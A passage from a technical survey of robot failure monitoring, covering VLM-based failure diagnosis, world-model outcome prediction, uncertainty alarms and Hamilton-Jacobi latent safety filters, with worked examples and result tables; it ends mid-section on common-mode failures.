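An alarm from STAC or RC-NF doesn't explain what went wrong, and a VLM can explain it incorrectly. *Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) improves the explanation by giving the VLM similar past failures, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system combines several video frames into one image, computes its CLIP embedding and finds the closest examples in a store of labeled images. The VLM, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives these examples with the new image. It then marks each part of the operation, such as the arm or the pallet, as normal, anomalous or unknown, and gives a reason.

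Across five warehouse and assembly tasks, retrieval raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average, without retraining. The exception was one setting of a task in which a mobile robot carried a stack of goods, where the lookup often returned the wrong kind of failure. Retrieval generally helped more when the embeddings of different failures were far apart.

The test images showed the same kinds of failure as those in the store, so the gain doesn't extend to failures that nobody has recorded. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of examples by altering successful runs to generate failures and training a VLM on them.

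Fail-RAG is also slow to detect a problem. Its published frame counts and sampling rates imply that one combined image covers about 10 seconds in most tasks and about 90 seconds when the robot stacks boxes on a pallet. It is therefore better suited to diagnosing a failure after a faster detector has stopped the arm.

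## Predicting a failure before it happens with a world model

RC-NF detects a slipping cup only once the cup has begun to slip. To stop the arm earlier, a monitor needs an estimate of what the arm's next movements will lead to. A world model can provide one. It is a learned model that predicts how observations, or a compressed form of them, will change under given actions. Monitoring with it takes three steps:

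1. An encoder $E$ turns the current image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t = E(o_t)$, a short list of numbers that summarizes the scene.
2. The world model $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first planned action. It then starts from its own prediction and applies the next action, so $\hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k)$, until it reaches the end of the plan.
3. A scorer rates the predicted states. The scorer can be a trained classifier or a VLM. Some monitors skip the rating and use the world model's own uncertainty as the alarm.

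If the robot has several candidate plans, it can repeat the last two steps for each plan before it moves.

### FOREWARN: a VLM that describes predicted outcomes

FOREWARN, a system from Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, uses a VLM as the scorer. A robot arm had learned three tasks from 100 human demonstrations each: grasping a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. Its policy could produce good plans but often chose bad ones. Wu and colleagues left the policy as it was and trained a system to choose among its plans:

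1. They trained a world model for each task on 300 recorded runs, which included demonstrations and the policy's own successes and failures. It predicts 64 steps ahead, about 4 seconds at the arm's 15 commands per second.
2. They replaced the image encoder of a VLM, Llama 3.2 Vision, with the world model. One new layer converts the predicted latent states into a form that the language part of the VLM can process.
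3. They wrote descriptions of the recorded runs, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", and trained the VLM to produce them from the predicted states. The world model stayed fixed, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights in the VLM.

During operation, the system samples 100 plans from the policy and sorts them into six groups. The VLM describes the predicted outcome of each group, then picks a plan based on the six descriptions and the task instruction.

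Wu and colleagues also changed the instructions so that a different plan became the right one. For example, the original cup task was to serve water to a guest, which favored grasping the handle. In the new instruction, the handle was covered with oil, so the arm had to grasp the rim. The table gives success rates for the cup, bag and fork, in that order.

| Method | Original instructions | New instructions |
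|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| Classifier on the predicted states | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| VLM that picks without describing | 80%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| VLM without a world model | 40%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |

With the original instructions, a small classifier did as well as the VLM. The VLM was worth the extra compute only when the instructions changed, because the classifier had learned a single definition of success. Under new instructions, the VLM that skipped writing a description did no better than the policy alone on any task. The samples are small. The paper reports 20 trials per rate, but there may have been only ten, because every rate is a multiple of 10 percent and the published margins of error fit ten trials.

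In a second test, FOREWARN correctly described 87 percent of the cup outcomes and 75 percent of the bag outcomes. Given the real future instead of the predicted one, it improved only to 92 and 77 percent. GPT-4o, which had no special training, scored 61 and 43 percent from images of the real future and about 35 percent from the world model's predicted images. Newer models may need less special training.

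The whole choice took 3.7 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the world model. The arm hasn't started to move, so the delay matters only if someone moves the cup in the meantime.

### When every plan is bad

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all six would crush the chips. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the system assumes that the policy has proposed at least one good plan and can't detect when it hasn't.

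Another version tested could support a refusal, because it judges a single plan as a success or a failure before the arm moves. Under new instructions, it was right about 75 percent of the time, with both kinds of error about equally common, which is too inaccurate for this purpose. If all six plans are bad, and it rejects each with a probability of 0.75 and makes independent errors, it will reject all six only 18 percent of the time. In the other 82 percent, at least one bad plan passes and the arm carries it out. Errors from one world model are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

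After a refusal, the robot also needs a fallback, such as holding still, calling a person, or following a safety controller computed inside the world model.

### An alarm from the world model's own uncertainty

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, describe a monitor with no VLM and no definition of a bad outcome. It compresses camera images with NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, an existing network for encoding images and video. A small world model, with about 570,000 trainable parameters, then predicts the next latent state from recent images, joint readings and actions. For each of the $n$ numbers in that state, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The alarm score is the average standard deviation:

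$$u_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i$$

Ward and colleagues trained the world model only on successful runs, so its uncertainty should be low in familiar situations and higher in unfamiliar ones. They smoothed this uncertainty score over 50 samples, took its highest value in each run, and set the threshold using successful runs held back from training.

Their first test used Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They disturbed the task by changing the block's color or by reducing or removing friction. Uncertainty was generally higher in the disturbed runs, but they show this only in histograms and give no detection rates.

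The second test used recordings of a real two-armed robot handling cables in a data center while a technician steered it from over 7,000 miles away. The main failure was a dropped cable. The test set had seven successful and nine failed runs, and the threshold was set for a target false-alarm rate of 15 percent on successful runs. The results below are averages over 32 ways of dividing the successful runs.

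| Alarm score | Failed runs detected | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95% | 12% |
| World model's prediction error | 88% | 12% |
| logpZO, a normalizing flow | 91% | 13% |
| Distance from the nearest stored normal example | 55% | 19% |
| Image reconstruction error | 46% | 19% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 25% | 35% |
| Random numbers | 26% | 45% |

The world model's lead over logpZO is 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of one failed run, so the two are practically tied on this test. The world model has about one twentieth as many trainable parameters as logpZO. Its false alarm rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the 32 divisions.

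Ward and colleagues give no lead time in seconds. In the one failure they show in detail, the robot began to pull at a cable that was already plugged in, and uncertainty then rose rapidly while the grippers still held the cable. Uncertainty also rose during three abandoned grasp attempts, none of which was a failure. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the uncertainty score fell back to normal, so a robot that resumed work whenever the score was low would have continued without the cable. The detection rate doesn't measure early warning either, because a run counted as detected even if the score first crossed the threshold after the drop.

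### A bad prediction and an uncertain one

FOREWARN's monitoring version raises an alarm when the predicted outcome is bad, while the Cosmos monitor raises one when it can't predict the next state with confidence. The oily cup example helps show where each would fail if nobody had told the robot about the oil. The table gives the responses expected from the two designs, not test results.

| Situation | Alarm from the predicted outcome | Alarm from uncertainty |
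|---|---|---|
| The gripper will close beside the cup, as in many recorded failures | Yes | Probably, if the model learned only from successes |
| The handle has a film of oil that the camera can't detect | No | No |
| The table has a new cloth, and the grasp is sound | Probably not | Probably |
| A person's hand is next to the cup | Unreliable, since no recorded run contains a hand | Probably |

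In the second row, the world model predicts a secure grasp with high confidence because every dry handle in its training data held firm, but the prediction is false. The third row shows harmless novelty. Ward and colleagues concede that a change in background color could set off their monitor. Wu and colleagues tried new table covers and objects of different colors and sizes, and report only a small drop in performance.

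World models can be confidently wrong even when no hidden hazard, such as oil, causes the failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts future images and a value that should be high if the task will succeed. They altered the actions in successful simulated demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, then ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, the model gave 79 percent of 484 confirmed failures a value above 0.5, the study's dividing line for success, and its values separated failures from successes no better than guessing.

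One explanation is that a training recording usually contains only one action for each situation, so a model can fit it well without learning what a different action would have done. Xu and colleagues retrained the model with the altered runs, both failed and successful. Compared with a model given the same amount of extra training on the official data, the retrained model rated fewer failures as successes (30 percent), but it raised more false alarms on successful runs (38 percent instead of 31). On a set of longer tasks, the model rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but it also rated 99 percent of successes as failures, and retraining barely changed this.

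Models that predict video can also show success for actions that fail. Xu and colleagues ran two evaluations with a real robot arm moving a cup, each using 15 action sequences that fail. When the extra training used only successful demonstrations, 27 of the 30 predicted outcomes looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. Training with altered runs reduced that number to 10 in one model and 12 in another. This measurement requires recordings of both outcomes, so it can test a video model before use but can't trigger an alarm on a working robot.

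The robot can at least use uncertainty to decide when to distrust a predicted outcome. A prediction of success is not a reason to continue when uncertainty is high, and even a prediction with low uncertainty may be false, as in the oil example.

### Error and computing cost over the horizon

A world model that predicts step by step builds each prediction on the last, errors included. Suppose every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

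$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \quad \text{for } L \neq 1$$

With an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 1 millimeter and $L$ of 1.05, the bound on the error in a cup's predicted position is 1.3 centimeters after 10 steps, 6.6 after 30 and 43 after 64. A 43-centimeter bound is too loose to predict whether the gripper will meet the handle. Contact makes the problem worse, because a difference of a few millimeters can determine whether the gripper lifts the cup or knocks it over.

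The amount of computation grows with the number of steps times the number of plans. FOREWARN's six plans of 64 steps require 384 predicted states, which is manageable because each state is a short list of numbers. A model that generates a full image for every step requires much more computation.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) found in *ReAP* that a longer prediction horizon did not give earlier alarms on simulated household tasks. Their monitor, ReAP, uses a detector to rate the risk in the current image and a predictor to estimate the latent state after a horizon of $H$ planned actions. The same scorer rates both states, and either can raise the alarm. The predictor estimates the future state in a single pass, which avoids step-by-step error, but a longer horizon still requires it to predict a more distant state. Its average first alarm came 46 percent of the way through a failed run with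 a horizon of 1, 5 or 10 steps, and 48 percent with 20 or 30, counting a missed failure as 100 percent.

Prediction caught additional failures. In one evaluation with 75 failed and 75 successful runs, the predictor was the only part to raise an alarm in 17 of the failed runs. It was also the only part to raise a false alarm in 7 of the successful runs.

### What earlier alarms cost

Lowering the threshold of almost any monitor can produce earlier alarms, but it also causes more false alarms in successful runs. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of setting the threshold for ReAP's detector. One sets a limit for each moment separately, and the other accounts for the many moments at which a run could cross the limit. With the first method, the average alarm came 15 percent of the way through a failed run, compared with 45 percent for the second. However, its balanced accuracy was 62 percent,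 compared with 74 percent for the second and 50 percent for guessing.

The same trade-off appears between monitors. The table covers 60 failed runs, each 535 steps long, and 90 successful runs of the policy π0 in simulation. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published detection counts and balanced accuracy. The timings cover only detected failures. They are approximate because a VLM, Qwen3.5, estimated when each failure began.

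| Monitor and what it checks | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger, uncertainty in the policy's actions | 59 of 60 | 93% | 64 steps before the failure began |
| STAC, agreement between successive plans | 56 of 60 | 78% | 41 steps before |
| ReAP, current image and predicted state | 47 of 60 | 5% | 24 steps before |
| SAFE-MLP, the policy's internal activations | 51 of 60 | 11% | 10 steps after |
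| FIPER, unfamiliar images and uncertain actions | 51 of 60 | 12% | 95 steps after |

Diff-DAgger raised an alarm on nearly every run, so its long lead time is weak evidence that it can predict failures. ReAP was the only one of the five to combine early warnings with few false alarms, but it missed 13 failures. ReAP's false alarm rate was 27 percent with another policy, OpenVLA. STAC did much better in its original tests as part of Sentinel, which used a different kind of threshold.

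Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, where balanced accuracy averaged 80 percent over three tasks. They recorded the alarms but didn't use them to control the robot, so the test doesn't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent a failure. At 15 commands per second, a lead of 24 steps would be 1.6 seconds, enough to stop an arm but not to bring in a person.

Failures are also harder to predict in long tasks, because a mistake may matter only much later. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that combines the predicted latent states from the whole run so far. Its balanced accuracy was 94 percent on runs averaging 253 steps, 80 percent at 1,484 and 78 percent at 8,557. The three sets of runs also differed in their tasks, and the set with the longest runs used a different policy and robot, so length may not explain the whole decline. These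 scores are for complete runs and don't measure how far in advance the monitor predicted a failure.

Foresight may also mistake a recovery for a failure. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a policy that rarely recovered from mistakes and applied it to one that often did, balanced accuracy fell to 52 percent, close to guessing. They suggest that the monitor had learned to treat a missed first grasp as the start of a failure, while the second policy could pick up another object and return to the missed one later. A robot that acted on those alarms would have interrupted itself while correcting its mistake.

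## Learned safety controllers whose failures are labeled by a vision-language model

Besides using a world model to warn of failures, engineers can use one to train a safety controller, which takes over from the robot's task policy shortly before a failure becomes unavoidable and steers away from it. The controller needs labeled examples to learn which situations count as failures, and a VLM could label far more images than people have time for. The VLM would label them before the robot starts work, so its response time would hardly matter, but the controller would learn its labeling errors.

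### A car, a wall and the last chance to brake

Many of these controllers are based on Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a form of the reachability analysis used in classical decision modules. Engineers first label the states that count as failures, called the failure set. The method then finds every state from which the robot can no longer avoid that set.

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall. Its state $s$ consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. In each one-second step, the car moves forward at its current speed. The driver can coast, which keeps the speed the same for the next step, or brake, which lowers it by 5 meters per second. Every state has a value:

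$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

- $h(s)$ is the failure function, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. Here it is the distance from the wall in meters, and a negative distance means that the car has hit the wall.
- $a$ is an action, either braking or coasting.
- $f(s,a)$ is the state one step later.

$V(s)$ is the smallest $h$ the car will reach if the driver takes the best action at every step from now on. The maximum picks the better action, and the minimum keeps the lowest $h$ along the way, because a collision counts even if nothing goes wrong afterward.

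The calculation starts with stopped cars, which stay where they are, and works backward:

| State | $h(s)$ | Value of the next state after braking | Value of the next state after coasting | $V(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m away, stopped | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 m away at 5 m/s | 4 | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| 9 m away at 5 m/s | 9 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 14 m away at 10 m/s | 14 | −1 | −11 | −1 |
| 19 m away at 10 m/s | 19 | 4 | −6 | 4 |

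The car in the fourth row still has 14 meters of clear road, but it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

A safety filter uses these values to decide which controller acts:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V\big(f(s, a_{\text{task}})\big) > \epsilon \\ \arg\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter allows the task policy's action $a_{\text{task}}$ if the next state has a value above a margin $\epsilon$, which can be zero if every value is exact. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the safest action. At 29 meters from the wall and 10 meters per second, the filter lets the car coast because the next state has a value of 4. At 19 meters, coasting would lead to a value of −6, so the filter brakes and the car stops 4 meters from the wall.

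If $h$ and $f$ are correct and the values are exact, a car that starts with a positive value never hits the wall. But a computer can fill in such a table only when a few numbers describe the state and somebody has written down $h$ and $f$. Nobody has a practical formula for either when the failure is candy spilling out of a bag.

### The same calculation inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced each part of the calculation with a learned one:

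1. A world model replaces $f$. The latent state $z$ takes the place of $s$, and the predicted next one, $\hat z'$, takes the place of $f(s,a)$.
2. A failure classifier replaces the formula for $h$. It learns from labeled images to give a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures.
3. A neural network replaces the table of values. It learns by trial and error on runs that the world model predicts, together with a second network that picks the safest action.

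To make the training settle on one answer, they use a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,h(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so a failure in the distant future counts slightly less than one in the next step. The second network learns from the predictions how to recover from danger, so it doesn't need demonstrations of recovery.

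Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The learned controller, which used images and the car's heading, kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states where an exact controller stays safe. A learned controller given the car's true position kept it safe from 246. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the image-based controller marked states as unsafe where a right turn was the only way to avoid the obstacle.

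In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they did not fall. In one recorded run, the value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier identified a failure at step 28, when they were lying on the table. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36 to 20 percent and raised the share of safe successes from 64 to 80 percent.

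The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag safely and 150 showed it spilling candy. They labeled the spills by hand. They also deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced this policy's spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and in 3 of those 4 only a single Skittle fell out. A better-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

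The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table, but not with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the M&M's bag as a similar object, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

### Why the guarantee no longer holds

Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can all be wrong. They write that the robot can be guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world".

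The car example shows how an error in the world model can cause a crash even when the value is calculated correctly from that model. If the model has learned that braking reduces speed by 10 meters per second per step instead of 5, it predicts that a car 14 meters from the wall and moving at 10 meters per second can stop 4 meters from the wall. The value there is then 4 instead of −1, so the filter lets the car coast from 24 meters to 14, where a crash is certain.

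*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the same effect in latent safety filters, which makes them intervene too late. The paper's proposed filter compares earlier predictions with what happened and uses the errors to build a range of latent states that the robot might be in. It then acts on the lowest value of any state in that range.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

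*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a world model failing outside its training data. A simulated car had to stay out of a region that none of the recorded drives entered. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly reappeared in a safe place. A value network trained on such predictions would learn that entering the region is harmless.

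Their filter, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a failure in its own right. It trains $K$ extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution $p_k$, and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is random but familiar, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and the two terms cancel. If each network predicts a different, narrow distribution, the average is much wider than any single prediction and $u$ is large. The uncertainty score of Ward and colleagues' cable monitor doesn't distinguish these cases, so a familiar but random outcome can raise it.

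UNISafe then extends the failure function:

$$\tilde h(z,u) = \min\{h(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The result is negative if the classifier reports a failure or the disagreement exceeds $u_{\max}$. Because the value network learns from $\tilde h$, the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, just as the car brakes before reaching the wall.

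In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Neither within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
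| UNISafe, with ordinary randomness counted as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The last version had the fewest failures, but it stopped the arm from finishing in more than a quarter of the runs. UNISafe failed half as often as the unfiltered policy but intervened far more than the older latent filter (38 percent compared with 7 percent).

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, after training it on 720 recordings that included 90 failures. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the older filter did.

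They set $u_{\max}$ by conformal prediction, using recordings of familiar runs. Like AESOP's threshold, $u_{\max}$ limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not limit misses. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar and safe state. In a kitchen unlike any in its recordings, every available action might count as a failure, leaving the safety controller with no familiar state to steer the robot toward.

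### Eleven VLMs as labelers

UNISafe still needs labels for known failures, and in the work described so far, people or a simulator supplied them. A filter trained on fixed labels also has a fixed definition of failure, so a new rule normally requires retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that can accept any image as the definition of failure at runtime. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a sentence instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

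A user can easily write a safety rule as a sentence, but training still requires a failure function that fits the rule. Tabbara and colleagues point out that many object-handling failures, such as putting something heavy on a fragile surface, have no simple distance formula. Nakamura and colleagues had suggested that VLMs could replace their hand labels. The VLM would receive an image and the rule, and its answer would be converted to a negative constant for a failure or a positive one for a safe state.

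To test whether the answers are good enough, Tabbara and colleagues recorded 5,000 simulated runs in which an arm moved groceries and bowls near a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book. They asked eleven models about 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. Each image combined a view of the table with a view from the arm's wrist. Their prompt named the objects to avoid and defined failure to include indirect contact, such as the arm pushing a can into the bottle. They took the correct answers from the simulator's contact records.

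| Model | Failures identified | Safe images passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% |
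| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Even the most accurate model missed more than four in ten failures. Five of the eleven models identified fewer than one in ten, although several of these were built for robotics. RoboBrain2.0-32B identified the most failures, but it mislabeled almost two thirds of the safe images as failures.

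Half of the test images showed failures, a far larger share than in most recordings. Suppose an engineer uses Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to label 10,000 images, 500 of which show a failure. At the rates in the table, it would correctly label 282 of the failures and miss 218. It would also label 456 safe images as failures, so most of its failure labels would be wrong.

Asking the question in other ways did not help. When the models received ten consecutive frames and had to say whether any showed a violation, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified only 37.6 percent of the failures. When they had to choose the safer of two images, GPT-5.5 did best, with 65.2 percent correct. Part of the difficulty is perception, since GPT-5.5 correctly named the object in the gripper in 46 percent of the images, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 74 percent.

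One difficulty in the test was that a simulator records contact exactly, but a gripper that touches a bottle may look the same as one that stops a millimeter short, especially in video stored at 256 by 256 pixels. Spills and fallen objects should be easier to recognize than light contact. The published results don't separate these cases, so a VLM might still be usable for labeling failures that leave visible traces.

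### How one wrong label spreads

A wrong label affects more than the state it belongs to, because every value depends on the values of later states. In the car example, a car that has hit the wall and stopped has a distance of −1 meter. Suppose the labeler sees only a car parked against a wall and calls it safe, so that $h$ becomes +1. The error spreads backward:

1. At 4 meters and 5 meters per second, braking leads to the mislabeled state, so the value changes from −1 to 1.
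2. At 14 meters and 10 meters per second, braking leads to the state in step 1, so this value also changes from −1 to 1.
3. At 24 meters and 10 meters per second, the filter now lets the car coast to 14 meters, and the car hits the wall. Had it braked at 24, it would have stopped 9 meters short.

The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the labeler labels a car parked 4 meters from the wall as a failure, the values at 9 and 19 meters become negative. A car that is 29 meters away at 10 meters per second then has to brake at once and stops 14 meters from the wall, which is only inconvenient.

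Because the equation takes the maximum over all actions, missed failures affect earlier values more readily than false alarms, which are less dangerous. A safe state labeled as a failure lowers earlier values only if the robot has no better way around it, whereas a failure labeled as safe raises them wherever any action leads there. The safety controller may even steer toward the mislabeled failure because its value is high.

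The classifier in a latent filter learns from thousands of labels, so a single random mistake would probably have little effect, but consistent mistakes are worse. If a VLM regularly misses contact on the far side of a bottle, the classifier learns to treat such contact as safe, and the value network then rates the approach to it as safe too. The low detection rates in the table are therefore more worrying than the occasional false alarm.

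### A filter trained on exact distances

Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the VLMs were not yet reliable enough to define failure. They instead trained their filter on distances from the simulator, defining $h$ as the distance between the arm and the nearest forbidden object minus a minimum clearance. The filter still used the VLM inside the policy π0.5 to turn the camera images and the sentence into the latent state.

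In the Safe Grab task, an arm had to carry a block to a goal without touching one or two named objects. In Safe Wipe, it had to clean a patch of the table while following the same kind of rule. The controller that proposed the actions did not account for the rule in either task.

| Input to the filter | Safe Grab: collisions | Safe Grab: task success | Safe Wipe: collisions | Safe Wipe: dirt removed |
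|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Camera images and a sentence | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| Exact positions and a coded rule | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |

With camera images, the filter prevented some collisions in Safe Grab, but the arm completed the task in fewer than half of the runs. This trade-off is slightly better than it looks, because a run counted as a success even if the arm hit something. Without a filter, at most 24 percent of runs could have been both successful and collision-free. The published figures don't include this number for the filtered runs.

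Collisions in Safe Grab were no rarer when the filter received exact positions. Its labels were also exact, so neither bad labels nor bad vision can explain the remaining 46 percent. Better VLM labels would not solve the problems Tabbara and colleagues observed. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it, and when two forbidden objects stood close together, it sometimes moved away from one and hit the other.

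The filter did respond to the sentence. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the object the controller steered toward in 26 percent of runs when that object was forbidden and in 74 percent when the sentence didn't mention it. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so most of the difference disappeared.

The simplest version of the filter took 43 milliseconds per decision, which fits within the arm's 50-millisecond control step. The main experiments used a version that compares up to 200 actions and picks the safe one closest to the original action. This version took about 220 milliseconds, and the simulator paused until it finished, which a real arm could not do.

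### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A correct failure label doesn't help a safety filter if the latent state lacks the information the label depends on. A world model learns to predict its own next latent state, and it can do this well while discarding details that matter for safety. A safe scene and a dangerous one may then have the same latent state, and a filter that relies on that state can't distinguish them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that latent filters fail when this information is missing.

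Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured what the loss costs. They sort recorded actions into cells, each with similar latent states and similar actions. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to refuse every dangerous one, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while blocking all the dangerous ones.

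In a test by Mootz and colleagues, a planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the ball's position and speed did not. The researchers compared three ways of using the safety labels, which came from the simulator. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2 percent of the dangerous actions. The trained filters could also make distinctions within a cell, so they refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

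| Where the labels were used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a classifier on the world model's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Also in the world model's own training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| In a separate image encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. The separate encoder lowered these rates to 6 and 1 percent. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, but they often stopped the ball before it made much progress.

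The fourth column shows a weakness that the overall average hides. All three filters accepted about 2 percent of the dangerous actions overall, but the first accepted 15 percent of those in which the block was the danger. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86 percent of the pairs.

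Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, although Kim and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that it would make the latent state represent the safety rule. The study covers only one maze and one world model, so the ranking may differ for others. A separate encoder also can't recover what the camera didn't record, such as the film of oil on a cup's handle.

### Work that does train on VLM judgments

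Some researchers use VLM judgments to train the task policy itself. *ShieldVLA* (2026) has a VLM score the safety of images against a fixed rubric, then trains an HJ value function on the scores. During fine-tuning, the policy learns to pursue its task when the value function indicates safety and to recover otherwise. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced the accumulated safety cost by 57 percent on average and improved task success by 0.13 compared with the earlier method SafeVLA.

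*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to simulated driving, but without reachability analysis. A VLM rated recorded scenes for safety from 0 to 1, based on the front camera image and the car's speed, and a world model learned to predict the ratings of future scenes. A low rating weakens the policy's incentive to make progress. A separate limit on expected cost applies regardless of the rating, so a wrong rating would distort training but leave that limit in place.

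A VLM can also define the failure set while the robot runs. Tabbara and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Santos and colleagues for robots that move on a flat floor. Each time a VLM updates the map of forbidden areas, the system repeats the HJ calculation. Such a robot's state can be described with a few numbers, so the calculation doesn't need a learned world model. But if the VLM overlooks a wet patch of floor, the robot can still drive through it.

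## When the monitor and the policy share a model or a camera

A monitor is least useful when it misses the same hazard as the policy, such as a wet patch of floor. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The cause may be a shared model, a shared camera, or a scene that is hard for any vision system.

### How often both fail

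A failure goes uncaught when the policy fails and the monitor misses it:

$$P(\text{uncaught}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{policy fails})$$

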